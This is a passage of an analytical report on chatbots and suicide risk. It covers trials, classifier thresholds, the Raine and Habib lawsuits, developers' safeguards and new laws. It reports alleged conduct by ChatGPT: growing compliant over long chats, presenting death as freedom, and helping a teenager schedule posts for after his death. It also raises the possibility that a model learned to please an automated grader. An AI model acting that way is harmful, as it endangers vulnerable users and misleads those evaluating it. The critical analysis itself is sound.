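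Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent talking, and the form of the chatbot affected that time. People who used the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who used text.

The result most relevant to the lawsuits is that participants who talked longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT as a result. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which doesn't account for changes in people's lives during the month. To show that long use causes loneliness, they would have had to assign some people to talk for longer than others.

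The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

A newer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), filled that gap by assigning people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of the same design with 183 participants. That trial found no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against the assumption that companion chatbots are addictive by nature, though loneliness had not led the participants to seek one out.

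Earlier work was more favourable to companions, but shows why a comparison group matters. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily chat. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, which had no chatbot, perhaps because the researchers' daily questions felt like someone checking on them. The chatbot group still reported less loneliness on most days.

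Observational studies disagree as well. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several in which companion users were lonelier on average and a subgroup became increasingly dependent, and another in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human contact. These findings can all be true if companions help many users slightly but seriously harm a few. A trial of 183 people could easily miss a serious effect on one user in a hundred. The MIT and OpenAI trial was larger, but its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about an eighth of the daily use the Raines allege for Adam.

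## Recognising a user at risk and acting on it

A chatbot that has grown more compliant over hundreds of messages is poorly suited to detecting that its user is in danger. Developers therefore also use a risk classifier, a separate model that scores messages for signs of danger such as self-harm. A classifier that scores each message separately does not become more compliant over a long, affectionate conversation, but it misses signs that are only clear from the rest of the conversation.

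### From a score to an action

If a user writes, "My family would be better off without me," the classifier might give the message a self-harm score of 0.62 out of 1. The score reflects how closely the message resembles known examples of self-harm content, not the chance that this user will attempt suicide. The system flags messages that score above a threshold chosen by the developer, so it would flag this one at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Another rule determines what happens after a flag, which might be a helpline notice, a switch to a more cautious model, a staff review or just a log entry.

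Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, explain that people who feel both a burden to others and cut off from them can come to want to die. Risk is harder for software to detect in a message that only hints at these feelings, without mentioning death or self-harm, than in an explicit statement.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a user raises recall, the share of at-risk users whom the system catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged users who are at risk.

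### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

According to Edelson and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems nevertheless "never stopped any conversations with Adam".

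If these figures are right, even a 90% threshold would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to act, so the threshold mattered less than what a flag triggered. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to outside help, but it is unclear whether the flags prompted any of those referrals.

It is also unclear whether the scores existed while Adam was alive. The lawyers say the software scored every message in real time. But they cite OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use, and anyone with the chats could have run them through it later. Unless the scores come from OpenAI's own records, they show only what the company could have known, rather than what its systems detected at the time. The lawyers also say that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, and that this "would have revealed textbook warning signs". Their wording suggests that nobody ran that analysis on Adam's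 chats.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked. It said this usually happened because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Such underestimation could explain why, as the lawyers also allege, the last photograph Adam sent scored 0% for self-harm. It cannot explain why nothing stopped the conversation after a message scored above 90%. OpenAI later commented on the lawsuits in more general terms in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), urging people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

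A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. If so, the company may have had software that could recognise Adam's distress but no procedure for acting on it.

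The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and certain images. In each of their examples, ChatGPT declines a single request, and in one it immediately offers to help with something else. The examples are good evidence that OpenAI could have blocked particular answers, but weaker evidence that it had a working way to end a conversation.

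### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share of users had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs.

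OpenAI warned that the estimate might change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the thing measured is so rare. The estimate also leaves out people who have suicidal thoughts but never mention them to ChatGPT.

Because few users are at risk, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag mostly people who are not. If 1,500 of a million users are at risk, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will catch 1,350 and miss 150. It will also flag 9,985 users who are not at risk, so only about 12% of the roughly 11,300 people it flags will be at risk. The others might include a crime novelist, a nursing student with an exam on depression, and an accountant who exaggerated when she wrote that another Monday in the office would kill her.

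The next table shows what might happen if the developer moved the threshold. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
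| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |

With the high threshold, nearly half the flags are correct, but the system misses 600 people instead of 150. No threshold eliminates both false flags and missed cases. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier or more information about each user.

Base rates also make accuracy figures misleading. According to OpenAI documentation cited by Edelson and colleagues, the company's tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.95% of them. The 99.8% figure presumably comes from a test set with a much higher share of self-harm content than ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure how many flags would be correct in ordinary use.

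A flag at the medium threshold is right only 12% of the time, but a flagged user is still about 80 times as likely to be at risk as a user picked at random. That is a good reason to ask the user a question, but not a good reason to send an ambulance.

### One message or a whole history

A user's history can improve these odds. Suppose messages about being a burden are ten times as common among at-risk users as among others. One such message raises the chance that its writer is at risk from 0.15% to about 1.5%, which wouldn't justify much concern alone. If the user also sends two other kinds of message, each equally telling and independent of the others, the chance rises to 13% with the second and 60% with the third.

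In practice, the signs that a user is at risk are rarely independent. A crime novelist may send all three kinds in one afternoon because they all come from the same chapter, and a system that counts them as separate evidence will greatly overestimate the risk.

How a system combines the messages also matters. A count of flagged messages would have shown roughly an eightfold rise, but their share of all messages would have changed little, because Adam's total use grew almost as fast.

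Saltz and Leibowicz call past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictor of suicide, and note that most AI systems have no access to this history. According to the complaint, however, Adam had told ChatGPT about four attempts. A classifier that judged his last photograph without that information lacked the best available evidence of his risk.

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats. In the company's own tests, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. An error in a note can affect later conversations that would otherwise have raised no concern. Even an accurate note can go out of date because, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, people can move towards a crisis and back again within one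 conversation.

### How chatbots compare with clinicians

The chatbot also has to judge risk itself, because it writes the reply whether or not a classifier has flagged the message. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on an inventory used to assess people who work with suicidal clients. The models rated how suitable various replies to a suicidal person would be, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts'. A lower score means closer agreement.

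Claude scored 36.7, ChatGPT 45.7 and Gemini 54.5, where lower scores are better. According to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude did better than trained mental health professionals had, ChatGPT did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more suitable than the experts did. A chatbot with that bias may also overrate its own answers.

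In a second test in 2025, McBain's team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide that experts had sorted by risk. They put each question to each chatbot 100 times, for 9,000 replies in all. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, call this test the most methodologically robust evidence in their review. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very high-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between low-, medium- and high-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions that could have helped a person die.

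Most of the difficult decisions lie in that middle range, where a user may be asking out of curiosity, for a friend or for himself. But the test measured whether a chatbot answered a question, and a direct answer is not always bad. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, which made it safer with dangerous questions and probably less useful to a worried parent asking about warning signs. *Beyond Simulations* put the same 30 questions to four other models and used the same measure, so it has the same limitation.

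Elbarbary and colleagues found similar problems when chatbots rated people instead of questions. In a study of fictional or simulated cases of veterans, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most urgent cases lower than mental health professionals did, and the least urgent cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which would miss nobody who needed admission but is useless for deciding who does. In another study, none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. Companies have since replaced most of the general models in these studies, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The gap in the middle range is still worth testing for, because a model that gets only the obvious cases right can look safe.

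Clinicians are an imperfect standard because they disagree with each other. The experts who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with half the time for random answers. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians with a detailed scoring guide agreed more closely, with a reliability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge mostly matched their consensus. This suggests that vague criteria cause some of the disagreement, and that a company could reduce it by specifying what a good reply must contain.

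Even a chatbot that agreed with clinicians about who is at risk could not reliably predict suicides. Elbarbary and colleagues cite evidence that traditional methods based on risk factors do only slightly better than chance. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Someone correctly flagged as at risk therefore needs help, but in most cases is not about to die.

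### What clinicians do about risk

Clinicians generally begin by asking directly about suicide. Research on screening has not borne out the common fear that asking will plant the idea. Question, Persuade, Refer, a common method, trains members of the public to ask whether someone is thinking of hurting himself and has a plan, then to persuade him to accept help and put him in touch with it. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could fill this role instead of acting as emergency services. The method suits chatbots because it doesn't require a diagnosis, which they cannot make reliably.

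A skilled clinician also separates the feeling from the belief. Saltz and Leibowicz give the example of a therapist who acknowledges that a patient feels like a burden and suggests looking at the evidence together.

Helplines offer a trained person at any hour, but some people in crisis do not know that they exist. Others avoid them because the staff may call the police if they judge the danger imminent, and the caller may end up in hospital against his will. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, so a chatbot that can only recommend treatment will often recommend something the user has already decided against.

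To make a safety plan, a clinician and patient write down the patient's warning signs, what helps him cope, whom he can contact, and how to put dangerous items out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. Anthropic now shows some Claude users a digital safety plan that they can fill in themselves. It may not work as well without a clinician, since part of the benefit may come from making the plan with somebody.

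A "warm handoff", in which a clinician personally connects a patient with the next source of help, also seems to work better than a referral alone. The research that Saltz and Leibowicz cite compared warm handoffs with electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. It does not show that a chatbot could do the same, or that doing so would prevent suicides. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it easier to reach a professional, a hotline or an emergency contact.

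The evidence on forced intervention is much less encouraging. Clinicians use the term "active rescue" for sending emergency services to someone without their consent. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people who had experienced suicidal crises that this can be fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people hide suicidal thoughts specifically to avoid it, so the practice can harm even people whom the police never visit. These accounts come from a consultation and don't show how often harm occurs.

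### Matching the action to the odds

In the example with the medium threshold, there are about 7.4 wrong flags for every correct one. An automatic action is therefore worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it harms someone flagged wrongly, and some actions easily meet that condition.

| Action | Cost if the user is not at risk | What can go wrong if he is |
|---|---|---|
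| Gentle question | A moment's awkwardness | He denies it |
| Crisis referral | Mild irritation | He ignores it or is afraid to call |
| Ending the chat | Loss of legitimate help | He is left alone after confiding |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | Help arrives too late |
| Telling a parent | Lost trust and perhaps a family quarrel | The parent reacts badly or is part of the problem |
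| Calling the police | A frightening visit, with some risk of violence | The same, and he may stop confiding in anyone |

A gentle question places little burden on the user and produces new evidence. Suppose the system asks all 11,300 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and half of those at risk say yes, as do 1% of the others. That gives 675 yes answers from users at risk and about 100 from the others, so a user who says yes is at risk about 87% of the time. The other 675 at-risk users have denied it, so a denial should not switch off every other safeguard.

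Showing a crisis referral to someone who does not need it does little harm. Anthropic uses a classifier to decide when to show a helpline banner on Claude.ai, and deliberately shows it for fictional scenarios about suicide too. A novelist can ignore the banner, so the system does not need to work out whether she is really writing a novel. The banners become less useful if users see so many that they stop reading them.

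Ending the chat mostly harms the people it is meant to protect. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when it classified a self-harm risk as highly probable. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3% reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports are weak evidence of an effect, but they are a reason not to assume that a suicidal user loses nothing when the conversation stops.

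Human review can make a stronger action safer. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 10% of the false alarms, the share of confirmed users who are at risk rises from 12% to about 55%. But with 900 million weekly users, the same classifier would flag about 10 million people a week, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A company can reduce the load by raising the threshold or reviewing only certain accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a small team reviews each case before ChatGPT alerts a person whom an adult user has chosen, and aims to do so within an hour.

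A parent who is alerted can sit with a child and remove dangerous items from the house, which a chatbot can't do. The possible benefit justifies a fair number of false alarms, especially if the alert says only that the parent should check in. An alert would also have suited Adam's wish to have someone notice, though it could endanger a teenager whose distress comes from violence at home.

Parents may also rely on alerts that are not sent. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Its wider test produced two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reported that OpenAI disputed the findings. That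 count does not give a failure rate, because some prompts may not have called for an alert.

The Raines' lawyers argue that any reasonable system would have recognised Adam's messages as an emergency, suggested help, ended the discussion and alerted "the appropriate authorities". Adam had described four attempts, so a call to somebody was surely justified, whether or not the law required one. But calling the police automatically whenever a classifier flagged a user would send officers to almost 10,000 people in every million who were not at risk. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, and Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did. Police referrals could also make the classifier less effective, because users who feared a visit would stop writing the messages it needs to detect.

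## The safety changes developers made and what they achieved

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a list of planned improvements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for longer conversations, better de-escalation with users in crisis and an easier way to reach emergency services. Ten months earlier, Character Technologies had also announced safety measures on the day Megan Garcia sued it. Both companies later made safety changes well beyond those they first announced.

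Some changes, such as retraining, affect what the model is likely to write to any user. Others, such as reminders to take a break, change the product around the model but not its replies. A company can also decide who may use the chatbot or which version they get. These access rules can protect a child even if the model is badly trained, but only if the company knows the user is a child.

### Character.AI: from warnings to a ban

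In October 2024 Character Technologies announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they write certain phrases about self-harm. It also promised a clearer notice that characters are not real people and a notification after an hour of use. These changes were for users of any age. The notice counters the belief that somebody is waiting at the other end of the chat, and the notification mildly discourages users from continuing. But the warnings come from outside the story, so the character can stay in its role throughout.

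That December the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, with tighter limits on romantic content. It was the first change to limit how far a character would go along with a young user's framing. The company also stopped teenagers from editing characters' replies. Such editing has made some of Sewell Setzer's chats hard to interpret. In 2025 the company added reports for parents. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says these cover a child's activity and time on the service.

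On 29 October 2025 Character.AI went further and said it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would first limit them to two hours a day and then reduce the allowance. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. The rule applies even if a teenager wants a private romance with a character. If Character.AI had applied it to Setzer, none of the alleged exchanges could have taken place, regardless of how the model had been trained.

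The ban depends on checking ages. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, described a sign-up process in which users entered their date of birth and could easily give a false one. Character Technologies announced a new age-assurance system along with the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the checks would work, although child safety advocates praised the ban. The company's own figures can't easily show how well the ban works, because they count a 14-year-old who passes the age check as an adult.

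### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did not exclude teenagers. It made a series of smaller changes, several of which apply to adults too.

| Date | Change | Level | Deference it limits | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Break reminders | Product | To the wish to continue | Anyone in a long session |
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive messages | Product | To the user's choice of model | Anyone whose message triggers it |
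| September 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | Product | To late-night use and the wish for secrecy | Teenagers with a linked parent |
| October 2025 | Retrained default model | Model | To ungrounded beliefs, plans for self-harm and exclusive attachment | Everyone using that model |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Access | To the age a user gives | Users who appear to be under 18 |
| February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o | Access | To a preference for that model | Its remaining ChatGPT users |
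| May 2026 (announced) | Safety summaries | Model and product | To the innocent appearance of a later request | Users who have shown signs of serious danger |
| 2026 | Trusted Contact | Product | To the wish for secrecy, with prior consent | Adults who choose a contact |
| 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Access | To requests for romance or friendship | Users identified as 13 to 17 |

During long sessions, ChatGPT displays a reminder prompting users to consider whether it is a good time to stop. They can dismiss it and carry on, so the decision to continue remains theirs.

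A more forceful change is routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI announced this plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that routing happens message by message and that any switch of models during a chat is temporary. Users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT.

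The replacement model still receives the earlier affectionate conversation, but it was trained differently and may be less likely to continue in the same way. The weak point is the decision to switch. If the system detects nothing alarming in a message, the ordinary model answers it, and a user who discloses suicidal thoughts and then changes the subject could soon be back with that model too.

The parental controls let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory, but cannot read the conversations. If OpenAI's systems detect possible acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. Adam Raine allegedly used ChatGPT until after two in the morning. Quiet hours would have interrupted that, but only if his parents had seen a need to limit what they thought was a homework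 tool.

OpenAI's age prediction system uses signals such as the times of day an account is active to estimate whether its holder is a minor. Adults it misclassifies as teenagers can prove their age. The company is much less likely to hear about teenagers misclassified as adults, because they have no reason to complain.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam used, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It restored the model for paying users within days after they objected, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. That month, Farivar (2026) described it as recently deprecated in *Lawsuit*, a report on a Georgia student who alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he was an oracle. The retirement mainly affected people who had deliberately kept using GPT-4o, some of whom presumably liked it for the warmth that the plaintiffs complain about.

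The safety summaries carry warnings from one chat to the next, which ChatGPT's memory allegedly failed to do for Adam. A separate model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and the company does not use them to personalise ordinary chats. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to take them into account, so ChatGPT may refuse one user a detail that it would give another. In OpenAI's tests of everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

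Trusted Contact offers something like the parental alert to adults who opt in beforehand. It is the only one of these measures that lets users decide, while they are well, that a later wish for secrecy should count for less. The separate version for teenagers combines age prediction with the stricter rules OpenAI had written for minors.

Other developers took similar steps. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and it shows a helpline banner but lets the conversation continue. Google cuts off high-risk conversations with Gemini, even when users of any age want to continue. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Like Character.AI, it removed companions for teenagers, but it still let them use its general assistant.

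### What OpenAI's scores measured

OpenAI published its most detailed results on 27 October 2025, for a new version of GPT-5 released on 3 October (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The company measured the update in three ways, and the results differed.

| Subject | Replies an automated grader rated compliant, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
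|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 42% | About 80% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |

"Compliant" means that a reply met OpenAI's own standards. The company writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and it asks outside experts to review the guides. It uses them both to train the model and to track its performance. That is reasonable, but it means a high score shows that the model has learned OpenAI's standards, not that users felt less suicidal, told a parent or called anyone.

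By the grader's scores, the share of failures on self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the 52% drop the clinicians found. On emotional reliance, the share fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, but the clinicians found a drop of only 42%. The clinicians were comparing the update with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI considered more prone to encouraging reliance than GPT-5, so one would expect them to find more improvement than the grader did.

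The gap might come from different test conversations, or the model may have learned to produce replies that an automated grader rates more highly than a psychiatrist would. A reply can include the approved sentence about valuing other people and still end by inviting the user to stay. For emotional reliance, the clinicians' figure seems the safer guide, but the clinicians belonged to OpenAI's own network, and a percentage fall does not show the starting point. A 52% drop could mean going from 40 bad replies in 100 to about 19, or from four to two.

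OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The estimates from real use avoid that problem, but OpenAI can count bad replies only in conversations that its systems flag as sensitive. If the systems missed a conversation like Setzer's last one, a bad reply in it would not be counted.

For long conversations, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult cases based on real situations. The accompanying chart covers users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had admitted this failure in August, and the improvement matters. But a model that reliably withholds instructions could still discourage a boy from confiding in his mother.

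The May 2026 results suggest that a lot was left to fix. OpenAI said that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on tests where the danger became clear only gradually, but its announcement gave no starting score. If the 50% was a relative increase, the earlier score was at most about two thirds, because anything higher would have risen above 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier score was at most 50%. Either way, these tests were much harder than the ones behind the 95% figure, or measured something different.

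In cases where the safe response depended on an earlier conversation, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave safe responses 39% more often after the change. Since the new score can't exceed 100%, the earlier score was at most 72%. These cases were also deliberately difficult, but they resemble Adam's situation more closely than a test with a single alarming message does.

### What outsiders found

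Independent tests support part of OpenAI's account. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, but they stopped recommending help sooner in the test by Nepal and colleagues. A single compliance score could miss such a decline, because a model can get worse at persisting with good advice while getting better at withholding dangerous information.

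The product changes have worked less well if the Youth AI Safety Institute was right about missing parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, a finding OpenAI disputes. Even a working alert system depends on several steps. In a hypothetical case where 30% of teenagers have linked a parent's account, the system flags half of the crises among them, and reviewers confirm 90% of those flags, parents would hear about roughly one crisis in seven (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135). Perfect detection and review would raise this only to 30%, so in this example persuading more families to link accounts would matter as much as improving the software.

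In its 2026 suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13, OpenAI's minimum age. If so, many children got past the most basic age check. But the allegation does not show how often age prediction, which is meant to separate teenagers from adults, makes mistakes. A useful independent test would need a large group of users with verified ages, and separate counts of minors classified as adults and adults classified as minors.

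### The death of Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. By then, OpenAI had retrained its default model, retired GPT-4o, offered parental alerts and begun to estimate users' ages. His parents, Charbel and Soha Habib, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 14 October. If their allegations are accurate, the newer protections have a serious gap.

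Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal. The complaint alleges that this changed in January 2026, according to *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026) in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7. After he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT allegedly became a kind of philosophy tutor and introduced bleak ideas about existence that he had not raised. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count proves little, since any discussion of ancient ethics would use those words.

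The family alleges that late on the night of 30 March, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life, and that its answer presented death as freedom. Youm7 reports that the reply came about six minutes after the question. ChatGPT usually answers within seconds, so there may have been other messages in between, which could make the reply look better or worse. On the night he died, he allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him.

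The alleged philosophy lessons were steering, because ChatGPT supplied the ideas. Such lessons are hard to forbid, since a clever 15-year-old may well want to read Schopenhauer, and ChatGPT would be a poor tutor if it couldn't discuss him. Helping with the posts was deference to a plan. If Mathias described the request as the complaint alleges, ChatGPT could have recognized the danger without inferring anything from hints or earlier chats.

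The model that wrote these replies has not been publicly identified. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family alongside Social Media Victims Law Center, refers to the design of GPT-4o when describing the coordinated proceeding it expects the case to join, but does not say that Mathias used that model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so the replies of March and April presumably came from a newer one.

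His account settings are also uncertain. The family alleges that the platform knew his age. That could mean that he had given a date of birth or mentioned school in his chats, or that OpenAI's system had estimated that he was a minor, and not all of these would necessarily have turned on the protections for teenagers. If the protections were on, they failed in a clear case. If OpenAI had classed him as an adult, the case reflects on age prediction more than on the rules for minors. It is also unclear from accounts of the complaint whether a parent had linked an account. His father said the family was "not worried" about ChatGPT, so his parents would probably have had little reason to set up alerts.

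The lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The family said the same about his health in a statement carried by Al Jadeed's *عائلة لبنانية تتقدم بدعوى ضد الشركة المالكة لـ chatgpt بعد وفاة ابنها*. These accounts make other explanations less likely but don't exclude them, because teenagers can hide distress from the people closest to them. OpenAI's general request that people reserve judgment on such lawsuits would apply here too.

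Charbel Habib attributes the change in his son to "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". If he is right, break reminders and safeguards for very long chats would hardly have mattered. One death is too little evidence to judge whether OpenAI's changes made dangerous replies rarer among hundreds of millions of users. But if ChatGPT did help the boy prepare for his death after he had stated his intention, OpenAI could not reasonably claim that its protections reliably catch even explicit danger.

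### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours of continuing use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

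California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include crisis referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish its details. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to AI, give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

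SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it could arguably include ChatGPT, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. New York's law defines covered systems as those designed to simulate a relationship, so the maker of a general assistant has more room to argue that the law does not apply. The difference could determine whether a law protects someone who uses an assistant as Adam Raine allegedly did.

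Both laws regulate companies' procedures more than what chatbots say to users. A company could satisfy much of SB 243 with a helpline message and timed reminders, and ChatGPT was already giving Adam helpline messages in 2025. Neither law expressly bans a chatbot from discouraging a user from confiding in his family. A company that keeps repeating a notice users ignore could also look diligent because the annual count of referrals would include each repeat.

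In 2026 states also used laws that are not specific to chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Because a state can treat a safeguard that works badly as a misleading promise, companies have a reason to be careful about what they announce as well as what they build. The allegations against OpenAI have not yet gone to trial.

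### What prompted the changes

The timing suggests that lawsuits had some effect. Character Technologies announced its first package of safety changes on the day Garcia sued. OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued and a more specific timetable a week later. But such systems take more than a day to build, and OpenAI wrote in September that the work "has already been underway". The lawsuits may have affected when the companies announced the changes and how much they promised more than whether they started the work.

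OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT three weeks before the Raines sued, when reports of users with delusions were already drawing attention to the chatbot. A lawsuit therefore cannot have been the only cause of that change. Publicity also worked against safety, since users' complaints led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the ban to growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. California had enacted SB 243 about two weeks earlier, but that law allows minors to talk to companion chatbots, so it did not require a ban. Fear of more lawsuits, perhaps along with an expectation of stricter laws, is a more plausible reason. The company may also have concluded that open-ended role-play could not be made safe enough for children. Its internal discussions would show which reason mattered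 most.

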